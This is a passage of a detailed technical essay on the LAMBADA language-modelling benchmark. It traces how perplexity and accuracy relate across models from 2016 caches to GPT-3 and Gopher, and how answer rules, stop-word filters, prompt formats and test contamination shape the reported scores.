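Ordinary text often has several acceptable next words, so it makes sense to judge a model by probability rather than exact matches. Paperno and colleagues argued that LAMBADA is different because people can name the missing word exactly, so a good model should be able to name it too, not just give it a high probability. They made accuracy the official measure and added perplexity and median rank only to compare models whose accuracy was at or near zero.

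That was reasonable, but the comparison needs care because the model with by far the best perplexity counted repeated words, which is quite different from the story understanding the benchmark was meant to test. The researchers called its perplexity of 768 respectable but acknowledged that the model was effectively unable to guess the word.

### The records up to 2018

The next large improvement in perplexity also came from a cache. Grave and colleagues stored the LSTM's internal state at each earlier position, along with the word that came next. To predict a new word, their neural cache compares the current state with the stored ones and gives higher probability to words that followed similar states. Unlike simple counting, this takes some account of context, and it needs no further training. On the development passages it cut the LSTM's perplexity from 4,088 to 138, but they did not report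 accuracy.

On the control set, the same cache raised perplexity from 94 to 129. Grave and colleagues point out that the target word appears in the passage in more than 83% of development items but only 14% of control items, so the best cache weight for one set is wrong for the other. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) shows the same trade-off for individual words with a similar cache. The cache reduced the loss on "Meridian", a name that occurs 161 times in a set of Wikipedia articles, by an average of 6.6 nats, which multiplies its probability by about 700. It raised the loss on "the" by an average of less than 0.02 nats. LAMBADA is close to the best case for a cache because nearly half its answers are repeated names.

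The LAMBADA perplexity record before GPT-2 is usually given as 99.8. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced GPT-2, credits that figure to Grave and colleagues, but their paper doesn't contain it. Their paper reports 138 on LAMBADA, and the nearest number in it is 99.9, for a different dataset called text8. The 99.8 is probably a mistake, and the true record was closer to 140.

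*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) reported perplexity and accuracy for models that could answer with any word in their vocabulary. The Universal Transformer applies the same layer repeatedly, and in one version the number of repetitions varies from word to word. On the test passages, an ordinary Transformer had a perplexity of 7,321 and an LSTM 5,174, both with an accuracy of zero. A Universal Transformer with six fixed steps reached a perplexity of 319 and an accuracy of 17%. The version with a variable number of steps reached 142 and 19%, which set the accuracy record for models allowed to answer with any word. Between these last two models, perplexity fell by more than half, but accuracy rose by only two points.

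Their control results show the reverse. The LSTM and the six-step Universal Transformer had nearly the same perplexity, 138 and 131, but their accuracies were 23% and 32%.

Chu and colleagues instead treated LAMBADA as reading comprehension, in which the system picks a word from the passage. They automatically built a training set of 1.6 million passages whose last word also appears earlier in the passage. Their best system scored 49.0%, and the correct word was among its top three choices 72.8% of the time. It could not answer passages whose last word doesn't appear earlier, and it scored only 9.3% on the control set, less than half the accuracy of the 2016 LSTM. Nabizadeh, Singh and Klakow, in *Outperforming Neural Readers Using Broad-Context Discriminative Language Modeling*, reached 58.9% with hand-built features that favored words from the passage. The first stage of their system ranked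 the correct word in its top ten for 83% of the development passages. With the correct word so often near the top, modest changes could now turn wrong answers into right ones, which had not been possible when its median rank was 87.

Hoang, Wiseman and Rush (2018) set the record of 59.23% in *Entity Tracking Improves Cloze-style Reading Comprehension*. They labeled each word with information such as whether it was a person's name and who was speaking, and they gave the system extra training in predicting repeated names. This raised accuracy from 55.6%, with the largest gains on names and dialogue. Language models no longer need such additions to track characters and objects. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that a model with 410 million parameters tracks them in stories at a human level.

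Restricting answers to words in the passage accounts for much of the gap between 19% and 59.23%. When Dehghani and colleagues trained the variable-step Universal Transformer to pick a word from the passage, it scored 56.25% on the same test passages. Even the ordinary Transformer, which had scored 0% as a language model, scored 39.88% this way.

Perplexities from this period aren't strictly comparable either, because vocabulary sizes differed. Paperno and colleagues used 60,000 words and Grave and colleagues used 93,215, while the dataset's readme, as copied on DagsHub, gives the number of possible answers as 112,745. A system that can only choose words from the passage has infinite perplexity over the whole test set, because about 19% of the answers don't appear in the passage. The most accurate system in 2018 was of this kind, so it had no usable perplexity. No accuracy was published for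 the neural cache, which had reduced perplexity the most.

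## GPT-2 in 2019: four model sizes and the effect of the answer rule

Until 2019, the systems with the best perplexity on LAMBADA were not the ones with the best accuracy. Radford and colleagues then trained four sizes of GPT-2 and tested them zero-shot. The largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, set records on both measures. Its perplexity was 8.63, compared with a true previous record of about 140, and its accuracy was 63.24%, four percentage points above the best specialized system.

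The four versions are useful for comparing the two scores because they differ in little except size. They share a tokenizer and a training set of about 8 million web documents, which the researchers collected by following links from well-rated Reddit posts. The last two columns of the table give the gain in accuracy over the next smaller model, divided first by the drop in perplexity and then by the drop in loss.

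| Parameters | Perplexity | Loss (nats) | Accuracy | Points gained per unit of perplexity | Points gained per nat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 35.13 | 3.56 | 45.99% | | |
| 345 million | 15.60 | 2.75 | 55.48% | 0.49 | 11.7 |
| 762 million | 10.87 | 2.39 | 60.12% | 0.98 | 12.8 |
| 1,542 million | 8.63 | 2.16 | 63.24% | 1.39 | 13.5 |

### Perplexity against its logarithm

From the smallest model to the largest, perplexity fell to a quarter of its starting value, while accuracy rose by 17 points. Put that way, the two scores seem to show different amounts of improvement. The relationship between them also looks unstable, since accuracy rose almost three times as much per one-unit drop in perplexity between the two largest models as between the two smallest.

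Most of this disappears when perplexity is replaced by its logarithm, the loss. Loss fell from 3.56 to 2.16 nats (39%), and the error rate fell from 54.0% to 36.8% (32%). At each step up in model size, accuracy rose by about 12 to 13.5 points per nat of loss reduction. Halving perplexity lowers the loss by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so each halving added 8 to 9 points of accuracy, whether perplexity started at 35 or at 16.

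Nearly all of the apparent mismatch in GPT-2's results comes from plotting perplexity instead of its logarithm. When accuracy is plotted against log perplexity, the curve bends slightly in the other direction, with accuracy rising a little more per nat of improvement as the models grew.

Mathematically, the rate didn't have to be this steady. Between the invented Models A and B, loss fell by 1.8 nats while accuracy stayed the same. Between Models D and E, accuracy rose by about 1,550 points per nat. GPT-2's rate of about 12 points per nat presumably reflects a mix of less extreme errors, more confidence in right answers, and near misses that became right, in proportions that changed little between sizes.

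### What four points cannot prove

Even the slight bend may be noise. Paperno and colleagues' test set has 5,153 passages, so an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The difference between two models would have a standard error of about one point if their errors were independent, and it is somewhat smaller because both are tested on the same passages. The last step covers only 0.23 nats, so a one-point error in accuracy shifts its rate by about four points per nat, which is more than the difference between 11.7 and 13.5.

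A bigger problem is that all the scores improved together as model size increased. If two scores both improve smoothly with size, plotting one against the other for only four models will give points close to a smooth curve, which looks straight over a short range. We can't infer from this pattern that lowering the loss by some other means would raise accuracy at the same rate. For instance, temperature scaling lowers the loss of an overconfident model without changing any of its answers.

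The linear trend also cannot continue to zero loss. At 13.5 points per nat, accuracy would reach only 92% there, but a model with zero loss is completely certain of every correct word and would score 100%. The rate must rise somewhere between 2.16 nats and zero, and GPT-2's results do not show where.

The accuracy gained per nat also depends on which text is used to measure the loss. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, perplexity fell from 37.50 for the smallest model to 17.48 for the largest. This is a drop in loss of 0.76 nats, compared with 1.40 on LAMBADA's target words, so the same 17-point gain in accuracy equals 23 points per nat of WikiText loss. Larger models improved much more on words that depend on a whole passage than on ordinary running text, which is mostly what corpus perplexity measures.

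One of GPT-2's accuracy scores did stall, on the common nouns in the Children's Book Test, where the model picks the missing word from ten candidates. The four sizes scored 87.65%, 92.35%, 93.45% and 93.30%. Doubling the size of the third model therefore did not raise accuracy, although perplexity kept falling on every body of text that Radford and colleagues tried. These scores were already close to 100% and had little room to improve, whereas LAMBADA accuracy was still far from its ceiling in 2019.

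### The stop-word filter

The accuracies in the table were obtained with a stop-word filter, which bars common words such as "the" from being the answer. Without it, the largest model scored 52.66%. Radford and colleagues found that most of its errors were valid continuations of the sentence but not valid final words. Nothing in the model's input indicated that the next word had to end the sentence. Common function words are rarely good endings, so the filter partly makes up for this missing information.

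*Validating Large Language Models with Relm* (Kuchnik, Smith and Amvrosiadis, 2022) gives an example sentence that blames somebody for what happened to a person. GPT-2 finished the sentence with "her", and a filter changed the answer to "Vivienne". Suppose "Vivienne" is correct and the model gave it a probability of 0.25 and "her" 0.40. The filter corrects the answer, but the probability of "Vivienne" is still 0.25.

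Across the test set, the filter was worth 10.6 points. Going from 345 million parameters to 1.5 billion was worth 7.8.

It is harder to establish whether the filter also affected the perplexity column. If a researcher only skips the barred words when choosing an answer, perplexity stays the same. But the researcher could also delete the barred words and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. If barred words held half the probability in the example above, "Vivienne" would rise from 0.25 to 0.50, and perplexity on that word would drop from 4 to 2.

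Radford and colleagues mention the filter only in connection with accuracy, and they give the perplexity of 8.6 in the same sentence as the unfiltered accuracy of 52.66%, which suggests that the perplexity was also measured without the filter. Later re-runs without a filter partly check this. In *GPT2 Reproduce results with lm-evaluation-harness*, Hugging Face user david5819 tested the smallest GPT-2 with the widely used library that Biderman and colleagues describe. *GPT-Neo 1.3B*, the description page for an open model from EleutherAI, the research group behind that library, gives results for the largest GPT-2 and two GPT-Neo models.

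| Model | Perplexity | Accuracy | Published perplexity | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117 million | 40.06 | 32.56% | 35.13 | 45.99% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 10.63 | 51.21% | 8.63 | 63.24% |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 7.50 | 57.23% | | |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 5.63 | 62.22% | | |

For GPT-2, accuracy in the re-runs is 12 to 13 points below the published figures, about the drop expected from removing the filter. Perplexity is also higher than published, by 0.13 nats for the small model and 0.21 for the large one. Rescaling after a filter would make the published perplexities lower than those in the re-runs, but so would small differences in the text or in how long words are scored. The published perplexities are probably unfiltered, though the re-runs aren't enough to confirm this.

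If they are, the original table compares perplexity on one task with accuracy on a slightly easier one. In the re-runs, where neither score has a filter, accuracy still rises at a roughly steady rate as log perplexity falls. It rose by 14 points per nat from the smallest GPT-2 to the largest, then by about 17 per nat from the largest GPT-2 to the smaller GPT-Neo and from the smaller GPT-Neo to the larger. The GPT-Neo models were trained on a different collection of text, the Pile, so the pattern isn't limited to GPT-2.

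The trend in the unfiltered GPT-2 results doesn't extend back to the models of 2018, however. Extrapolated to a perplexity of 319, it gives an accuracy of about 3%, whereas the six-step Universal Transformer scored 17% at that perplexity. The comparison is rough because the Universal Transformer used a different vocabulary, but the gap is large enough that the relationship between perplexity and accuracy in one kind of model shouldn't be assumed to hold for another.

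### Four answer rules, one model

Kuchnik and colleagues varied the answer rule while keeping the model fixed. Their system, ReLM, lets a tester describe the permitted answers as a pattern and then searches for the most probable string that fits it. They tried four patterns on the smallest and largest GPT-2 models, using the first 500 passages of OpenAI's version of the test set.

| Permitted answers | GPT-2, 117 million | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
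|---|---|---|
| Any string of letters | 27.0% | 41.6% |
| Only words from the passage | 43.0% | 56.6% |
| Any string of letters, but the text must end there | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| The same, with stop words barred | 52.2% | 71.0% |

All four rules also allow closing punctuation. The large model has the same parameters and ordinary target-word perplexity in each row, but its accuracy varies by 29 points. The small model scores more than 10 points higher under the most helpful rule than the large model does under the least helpful one.

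The first rule scores badly partly because it allows fragments of words as answers. In one passage the correct answer is the name "Joran", but the large model answered "J". A search for the most probable string always has this problem, because a whole name can never be more probable than its first token. Restricting answers to words from the passage, which include "Joran" but not "J", fixed this case.

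The third rule drops that restriction and instead requires the special token that marks the end of a text to follow the answer. This adds a constraint that Radford and colleagues found the model was missing, that the answer must be the last word. One passage ends with a character able to get somewhere on their own, "but", followed by the missing word, the name "Shane". Limited to words from the passage, the model answered "I", which would start another clause. When the text had to end there, it answered "thanks", which is wrong but plausible as a last word.

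The stop-word filter then removes pronouns. Under the third rule, "him", "her", "me" and "it" made up about 7% of the large model's answers. With the filter, the most common answers included names such as "Helen" and "Gabriel", and the top five made up only 3% of the total. The five most common correct answers also made up 3%.

The rule also changes how much scaling seems to help. The large model leads the small one by 14.6 points under the first rule, 13.6 under the second, and almost 19 under the last two. With a sample of 500 passages, each accuracy has a standard error of about two points, so the exact size of these gaps is uncertain, though the effect of the rules themselves is far larger than this error.

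Radford and colleagues found that restricting GPT-2 to words from the passage hurt performance, because 19% of the answers don't appear there. Kuchnik and colleagues found that the same restriction raised accuracy by 15 points. Both findings can be right, because the restriction removes many bad answers when the model could otherwise give any fragment or conjunction. After a stop-word filter has removed many of those, the restriction has fewer left to remove but still rules out those 19% of correct answers.

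With every constraint in place, the small model scored 6 points higher than OpenAI had reported, and the large model 8 points higher. Kuchnik and colleagues suggest that the first 500 passages may be easier, that their more thorough search may help, or that they may have represented the task slightly differently. They couldn't check the last explanation because OpenAI hadn't published reference code for the test.

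### Original text, last tokens and prompts

An answer rule is applied to probabilities the model has already produced, so it can change accuracy but not perplexity. Changing the text the model reads can affect both. Many older benchmarks use standardized text, with punctuation and contractions split from their words, which is unusual in the web pages GPT-2 was trained on. Radford and colleagues reversed such changes on several datasets and lowered GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5. For LAMBADA, they used a version without preprocessing.

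*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021) introduced T0, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on many tasks phrased as written instructions. T0 first scored 18.7% on LAMBADA. A cloze prompt, which presents the task as filling in a blank, raised this to 27.8%. Switching to the version of the text that OpenAI had used for GPT-3 added almost 13 points, bringing the score to 40.5%. Together, the two changes more than doubled T0's score without any change to the model. They also raised the score of T5+LM, the model T0 was built from, from 6.2% to 10.7%.

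T0's low scores also show that LAMBADA accuracy can be a poor measure of ability on other tasks, since T0 matched or beat GPT-3, a model about 16 times its size, on 9 of 11 other datasets. Prompt form affects GPT-3's LAMBADA accuracy too. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that the smallest GPT-3 model scored 42.7% with no solved example in the prompt and 22.0% with one.

When an answer spans several tokens, a tester can require the model to produce the whole word, or can supply all but the last token and ask only for that. In the earlier example, "lighthouse" is split into "light" (probability 0.2) and "house" (0.9). Scoring the whole word gives a perplexity of 5.6, and the model gets it wrong if any other token outranks "light". If the tester scores only the last token, the perplexity is 1.1 and the answer is right. Nearly half of LAMBADA's answers are names, which tokenizers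 often split, so this choice can affect a model's results considerably.

The last-token rule may have contributed to GPT-2's published accuracies. Whitammer, Wang and Jojic (2021), in *Coherence boosting*, tried to replicate OpenAI's test and found that the original paper omitted some details. Following a public discussion of GPT-2's code, they came close to the published accuracies by predicting only the last token of each word. They scored 57.29% with the second-smallest model, compared with OpenAI's 55.48%, and they mention no stop-word filter. Two different methods therefore give roughly the same accuracies. OpenAI credits the filter, and the unfiltered whole-word re-run of the largest model supports this, since its score of 51.21% is close to OpenAI's unfiltered 52.66%. Without the original code, nobody outside OpenAI can be sure which method produced the published accuracies.

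Whitammer and colleagues then raised the 57.29% to 73.53% without training the model any further. Their method runs the model twice, once on the whole passage and once on only the last few tokens, and favors words that the whole passage makes more likely:

score(w) = p_full(w) × p_short(w)^α

Here p_full and p_short are the probabilities from the two runs, and α is a negative number. For this model, the best setting on LAMBADA's development passages was α = −0.5 with a short run of 11 tokens. A word that is likely only because of the phrase just before it has a high p_short, so it becomes relatively less likely. A character's name from several sentences back has a very low p_short, so it becomes relatively more likely. Unlike a stop-word filter, this adjustment changes the relative probabilities of all the words. It would therefore change perplexity too, but the paper reports only accuracy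 for LAMBADA. The gain of 16 points suggests that the correct word was often close behind the top prediction, and that GPT-2 had picked up more from the passage than its unadjusted top predictions showed.

Differences in scoring can also make perplexity and accuracy appear to diverge when they may not. *Megatron-LM* (2019) reports results for GPT-2-style models trained from scratch. Its 355-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 19.31 on WikiText-103, much better than the 26.37 of OpenAI's model of about the same size, but its LAMBADA accuracy was 45.18%, compared with 55.48% for OpenAI's model. A reader comparing the two papers might conclude that improving perplexity had lowered accuracy by ten points.

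Different training data could explain some of this, but the scoring is the likelier cause. An accuracy of 45.18% falls between the unfiltered re-runs of the smallest and largest GPT-2, as an unfiltered score for a model of this size should. If Megatron's scores are unfiltered, its 8.3-billion-parameter model, at 66.51%, improved on GPT-2 by about 14 points. The paper compares it with the filtered 63.24%, which makes the improvement look like about 3 points. Megatron's software has since offered both treatments of long words. According to its instructions, as revised by Casper, it measures accuracy on the last token by default, and testers have to add the "strict-lambada" option to require the whole word.

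### What the common test code computes now

Most LAMBADA scores for open models now come from the lm-evaluation-harness, the library used in the re-runs above. Its usual LAMBADA task, "lambada_openai", uses OpenAI's version of the text, as EleutherAI confirms. The harness calculates perplexity per word and counts an answer as correct only if greedy decoding gets the whole word right. It applies no stop-word filter and includes no solved example unless the tester adds one.

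This means both scores come from the same items and probabilities, so the harness is well suited to comparing them. It also means that its accuracies are about 12 points lower than those in OpenAI's GPT-2 table, so anyone who compares a new model's harness score with the 63.24% from 2019 will underestimate the progress since then. NVIDIA's *Run Evaluation Using a Task Without a Pre-Defined Config*, a guide to the company's testing tools, runs the same task.

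Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, can also score only the target tokens, but UK AISI's *Perplexity* describes two ways of averaging them. One gives every token equal weight, so long words count for more, and the other gives every passage equal weight. Both divide by the number of tokens, so "lighthouse" would have a perplexity of 2.4 instead of the harness's 5.6. DeepEval, another testing library, puts five solved examples in the prompt by default, which is also the maximum. Its overall score is the share of answers that exactly match the target word, and it does not report perplexity.

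## The 2020 dispute over diminishing returns on LAMBADA

In early 2020, Microsoft's *Turing-NLG* was the largest published language model, with 17 billion parameters. It scored 67.98% on LAMBADA, only 1.5 points more than a model half its size. Some researchers took this as a sign that training ever larger models on text was yielding diminishing returns. OpenAI soon responded with GPT-3, which had ten times as many parameters and scored 76.2%, or 86.4% when the prompt presented the task differently. Both sides argued from accuracy, but the developers also published perplexities, which make the disagreement easier to resolve.

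### From 8.3 to 17 billion parameters

Microsoft's model was twice the size of the largest of the three models that NVIDIA trained for *Megatron-LM*. Microsoft copied NVIDIA's training settings and used the same type of data, so the two models differ mainly in size.

| Model | WikiText-103 perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | Points gained per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, 355 million | 19.31 | 45.18% | |
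| Megatron-LM, 2.5 billion | 12.76 | 61.73% | 5.9 |
| Megatron-LM, 8.3 billion | 10.81 | 66.51% | 2.8 |
| Turing-NLG, 17 billion | 10.21 | 67.98% | 1.4 |

The gain per doubling halves from each row to the next. But the last gain amounts to only 76 of the 5,153 test passages and has a standard error of up to 0.9 points. If accuracy had kept rising at 2.8 points per doubling, Turing-NLG would have scored 69.4%, which is 1.4 points higher than its actual score. Chance could explain part of that shortfall.

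Turing-NLG's perplexity on WikiText also improved only slightly, falling by less than 6%, or 0.06 nats of loss. Its LAMBADA accuracy therefore rose by about 26 points per nat, compared with about 29 for the step from 2.5 to 8.3 billion parameters. There is little sign that the two measures diverged.

One likely reason for the small gain is that all four models were trained on the same amount of text, about 157 billion tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, published two years later, gives a formula that can be used to roughly estimate the effect. Going from 8.3 to 17 billion parameters with that much text lowers the predicted loss by about 0.04 nats, while keeping the smaller model and doubling the text lowers it by about 0.05.

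### The case for diminishing returns

*Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) argued that text alone isn't enough to learn what words mean. People understand each other because they share experience of the physical world and social life, so the paper proposed that models also learn from perception, acting in the world and social interaction. It used LAMBADA to illustrate how learning from text could produce both impressive results and diminishing returns.

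Bisk and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on April 21, 2020. The GPT-3 paper quotes its claim that expanding hardware and data sizes by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward", and gives the 1.5-point gain from a doubling of model size as Bisk and colleagues' evidence for it. The final version, from November, compares more models and notes that GPT-2, the largest Megatron-LM model and Turing-NLG scored "within a few points of each other", although the largest has eleven times as many parameters as the smallest.

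This comparison is flawed because GPT-2's 63.24% depends on the stop-word filter. Microsoft noted under its own results that neither Megatron-LM nor Turing-NLG used one. Without the filter, GPT-2 scored 52.66%, so the three models' scores spanned 15 points, not 5.

### GPT-3 without solved examples

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, each on 300 billion tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives LAMBADA accuracy and perplexity for all eight. These are the zero-shot results, for which the model continues the passage.

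| Parameters | Accuracy | Perplexity | Points gained per doubling of size | Points gained per nat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 42.7% | 18.6 | | |
| 350 million | 54.3% | 9.09 | 7.8 | 16 |
| 760 million | 60.4% | 6.53 | 5.5 | 18 |
| 1.3 billion | 63.6% | 5.44 | 4.1 | 18 |
| 2.7 billion | 67.1% | 4.60 | 3.3 | 21 |
| 6.7 billion | 70.3% | 4.00 | 2.4 | 23 |
| 13 billion | 72.5% | 3.56 | 2.3 | 19 |
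| 175 billion | 76.2% | 3.00 | 1.0 | 22 |

OpenAI presented the 76.2% as a gain of 8 points over Turing-NLG and concluded that scaling up was still promising. But its table shows diminishing returns to size. The gain per doubling falls from 7.8 points to 1.0, and the share of errors each doubling removes from 14% to 4%.

The tenfold increase in parameters also accounts for only about 3 of the 8 points. The 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 already beat Turing-NLG, which is two and a half times as large. Interpolating between the 13-billion and 175-billion models suggests that a GPT-3 of Turing-NLG's size would have scored about 73%. The remaining 5 points or so come from other differences, of which the training text is the most likely. GPT-3 had nearly twice as much of it, including two large collections of books.

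In their final version, Bisk and colleagues took GPT-3 into account and called its 8-point gain impressive "but still leaving 25% unsolved". OpenAI had quoted them as rejecting expansion altogether, but they now expected it to bring further gains, though the slope of those gains "is quickly decreasing". They credited all 8 points to the extra parameters, which makes returns to size look better than they were. Their broader case against relying on text is harder to support with these numbers, because more text, or more suitable text, probably produced most of the improvement.

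Log perplexity fell more slowly as the models grew. The first step in the table lowered it by 0.48 nats per doubling of size, and the last by only 0.05. The gain in accuracy per nat did not shrink. Accuracy rose by 17 points per nat between the smallest GPT-3 and the 1.3-billion-parameter model, and by 21 points per nat from there to the largest. The rates for single steps are noisy, because a one-point error in accuracy can shift them by several points.

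GPT-2's published accuracies include the filter and GPT-3's zero-shot accuracies appear not to, so it is better to compare GPT-3 with the unfiltered re-runs of GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. A straight line between the re-runs of the largest GPT-2 and the smaller GPT-Neo gives an accuracy of 53.9% at a perplexity of 9.09. The GPT-3 model with that perplexity scored 54.3%. The smallest GPT-3 is also within a percentage point of the line through the re-runs, so the three families follow nearly the same curve over this range.

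GPT-3's results also show where accuracy starts rising fast enough to reach 100% at zero loss, which GPT-2's results did not show. From the largest GPT-3 model's score, accuracy would have to rise by an average of 21.7 percentage points per nat of loss reduction to get there, about the rate at which the larger GPT-3 models were already improving.

LAMBADA was also a poor basis for judging scaling in general, because someone using a different benchmark could have reported accelerating progress or none at all. Between the 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter models, zero-shot accuracy rose by 3.7 points on LAMBADA and by 22.5 points on TriviaQA, where GPT-3 had to answer trivia questions from memory. Accuracy fell by 5.7 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

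### The fill-in-the-blank format

GPT-2's prompt did not indicate that the answer must end the sentence, and the filter only partly made up for this. For GPT-3, OpenAI instead put solved examples in the prompt, with a blank in place of the last word, such as: "Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend ____. → Bob". The test passage has the same form and ends with the arrow. The examples indicate to the model that its answer should be exactly one word and should complete the sentence.

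The few-shot results use 15 examples from LAMBADA's development set, according to the paper's appendix.

| Parameters | One-shot accuracy | One-shot perplexity | Few-shot accuracy | Few-shot perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 22.0% | 165 | 22.0% | 165 |
| 350 million | 47.1% | 11.6 | 40.4% | 27.6 |
| 760 million | 52.6% | 8.29 | 63.2% | 6.63 |
| 1.3 billion | 58.3% | 6.46 | 57.0% | 7.45 |
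| 2.7 billion | 61.1% | 5.53 | 78.1% | 2.89 |
| 6.7 billion | 65.4% | 4.61 | 79.1% | 2.56 |
| 13 billion | 69.0% | 4.06 | 81.3% | 2.56 |
| 175 billion | 72.5% | 3.35 | 86.4% | 1.92 |

With this format, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 42.7% to 22.0%, and its perplexity rose from 18.6 to 165. This is probably because the format removes the help a model gets from ordinary grammar. When a passage breaks off after "he put down the", a noun has to follow. In the new format, a blank and an arrow separate those words from the answer, so the model first has to infer that whatever follows the arrow belongs in the blank. If it misses this pattern, it can only guess what comes after an arrow.

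Models of every size did worse with one example than with none. OpenAI suggests that even large models need several examples to recognize the pattern. With several examples, the models with 2.7 billion or more parameters scored 9 to 11 points higher than with none.

This makes GPT-3's 86.4% a poor measure of what scale contributed. It is 18 points above Turing-NLG's score, but more than half of that difference comes from the new prompt. With the new prompt, a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 (78.1%) beat the full GPT-3 without it (76.2%). It also beat Turing-NLG by 10 points with less than a sixth of the parameters. Scale still matters indirectly, because the small models couldn't use the format.

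The appendix also lists a score of 77.8% for the full model on a version of the test without blanks. That prompt probably contained solved examples too, since the score differs from the zero-shot result. If so, the examples alone raised the score by less than two points, and most of the improvement came from the blanks.

The results also weaken the claim that a quarter of LAMBADA was still unsolved. The full GPT-3 got 23.8% of the passages wrong zero-shot, and the new prompt removed more than 40% of those errors without further training. For many of these passages, the model could evidently predict the right word once the prompt indicated the kind of answer required.

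Perplexity and accuracy mostly improved together in these tests, with two exceptions. For the 760-million-parameter model, going from zero-shot to few-shot raised accuracy from 60.4% to 63.2% but slightly worsened perplexity, from 6.53 to 6.63. The few-shot models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters had the same perplexity, 2.56, but the larger model's accuracy was 2.2 percentage points higher. Chance in the choice of test passages is unlikely to explain a difference this large, though the choice of few-shot examples may have contributed.

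### Test passages in the training data

A model trained on a passage may reproduce the last word from memory instead of predicting it from the context. OpenAI tried to remove benchmark passages from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left many of them in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. The researchers instead measured the overlap after training, flagging any test passage that shared a run of 13 words with a training document. This flagged 2,209 of LAMBADA's 5,153 passages, or 43%, and OpenAI judged that much of the overlap was genuine.

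It seems to have made little difference. In the few-shot test, GPT-3 scored 86.9% on the flagged passages and 86.0% on the rest, a gap with a standard error of about one point. The blanks make memorization less useful, because the model has to give its answer after an arrow and can't just continue a sentence it remembers. In the version without blanks, the scores were 78.5% and 77.2%, a difference that could also be due to chance.

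OpenAI acknowledged that this method could miss an effect of memorization if the unflagged passages happened to be easier. This is unlikely to have hidden much, because OpenAI's small models, which can memorize much less, showed similar differences between flagged and unflagged items across the benchmarks.

In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh and colleagues, who built T0, objected that OpenAI had changed the prompt and used a non-standard version of the text, and that GPT-3 had trained on the collection of novels LAMBADA comes from. They suspected that this explained at least part of the gap between T0's 40.5% and the 72.5% of a GPT-3 model of about the same size. They also checked T0's training data and found matches for only 15 LAMBADA passages.

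Some of these claims are overstated. They wrote that 57% of the test passages appeared in GPT-3's training set, but 57% is the share that OpenAI found to be clean. OpenAI's paper describes its book data only as two "internet-based books corpora" and doesn't identify either as that collection. If seeing a passage in training raises accuracy by about a point, it can't explain much of a 32-point gap.

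Models whose training data overlaps less with LAMBADA provide a better check. NVIDIA left the novels out of Megatron-LM's training data because they overlap with the test, and found that at most 1.4% of the test's eight-word sequences also appeared in the remaining data. Its three models, from smallest to largest, scored about 9, 5 and 4 points below GPT-3 models of similar size, but they had also trained on about half as much text.

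The closest match is Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model that DeepMind trained along with five smaller ones. For *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) removed training documents that closely resembled passages in LAMBADA and several other tests. Each Gopher model trained on 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 did. At five roughly comparable sizes, from about 120 million parameters up to the largest models, Gopher's zero-shot accuracy on LAMBADA was 1.5 to 2.4 points lower than GPT-3's. Larger models memorize more, so the gap should widen with size if memorization were the main reason for it. The gap doesn't widen, so contamination probably inflated GPT-3's scores by two points at most.

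### Gopher's accuracy beside two corpus perplexities

Rae and colleagues also reported how well the six models predict ordinary text from WikiText-103 and from Curation Corpus, a dataset made for testing summaries.

| Parameters | LAMBADA accuracy | WikiText-103 perplexity | Curation Corpus perplexity | Points per nat (WikiText-103) | Points per nat (Curation Corpus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 30.1% | 41.54 | 29.41 | | |
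| 117 million | 41.2% | 28.01 | 19.26 | 28 | 26 |
| 417 million | 51.9% | 19.48 | 13.65 | 29 | 31 |
| 1.4 billion | 62.1% | 14.29 | 10.50 | 33 | 39 |
| 7.1 billion | 68.5% | 10.81 | 8.77 | 23 | 36 |
| 280 billion | 74.5% | 8.12 | 7.75 | 21 | 49 |

LAMBADA accuracy began to lag behind perplexity on WikiText-103 after 1.4 billion parameters, rising by 21 to 23 points per nat of improvement instead of 33. Measured against perplexity on Curation Corpus, the same accuracies rose most per nat in the last step. The results differ because perplexity fell by only 12% on Curation Corpus in that step, compared with 25% on WikiText-103.

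A researcher who measured perplexity only on WikiText-103 might conclude that better prediction was no longer improving accuracy, while one who used only Curation Corpus might conclude that it was improving accuracy faster than ever. Using GPT-3's perplexity on LAMBADA's own target words avoids this problem. OpenAI couldn't have used WikiText-103 for the comparison anyway, because GPT-3's training data contained all of that test.

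Gopher's accuracy on LAMBADA improved about as little with size as GPT-3's did. It rose by 1.1 points per doubling as the model grew from 7.1 to 280 billion parameters. Rae and colleagues also found that the largest model's loss on many texts was higher than expected from the trend in the smaller models. They suggested that the largest model might have needed more training, or that the trend might change at that size.

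### How much room is left

Whether 76% or 86% accuracy is close to the ceiling depends on how well people do. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it put human accuracy on LAMBADA at 95% or more and human perplexity at about 1 to 2. By those figures, few-shot GPT-3 had already reached human-level perplexity, at 1.92, but its accuracy was still almost nine points short of 95%.

Shlegeris and colleagues note that OpenAI gave no source for its perplexity estimate. They think it was probably an educated guess based on how Paperno and colleagues had built the dataset, in which two readers in a row had to guess each missing word. That rule does not guarantee an accuracy of 95%, because some passages get in through lucky guesses. Suppose that in 10 of every 100 candidate passages, 95% of readers can guess the word, and in the other 90, only 10% can. Two readers in a row would succeed on about nine of the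 easy passages and one of the hard ones. A third reader would then get about 87% of these right.
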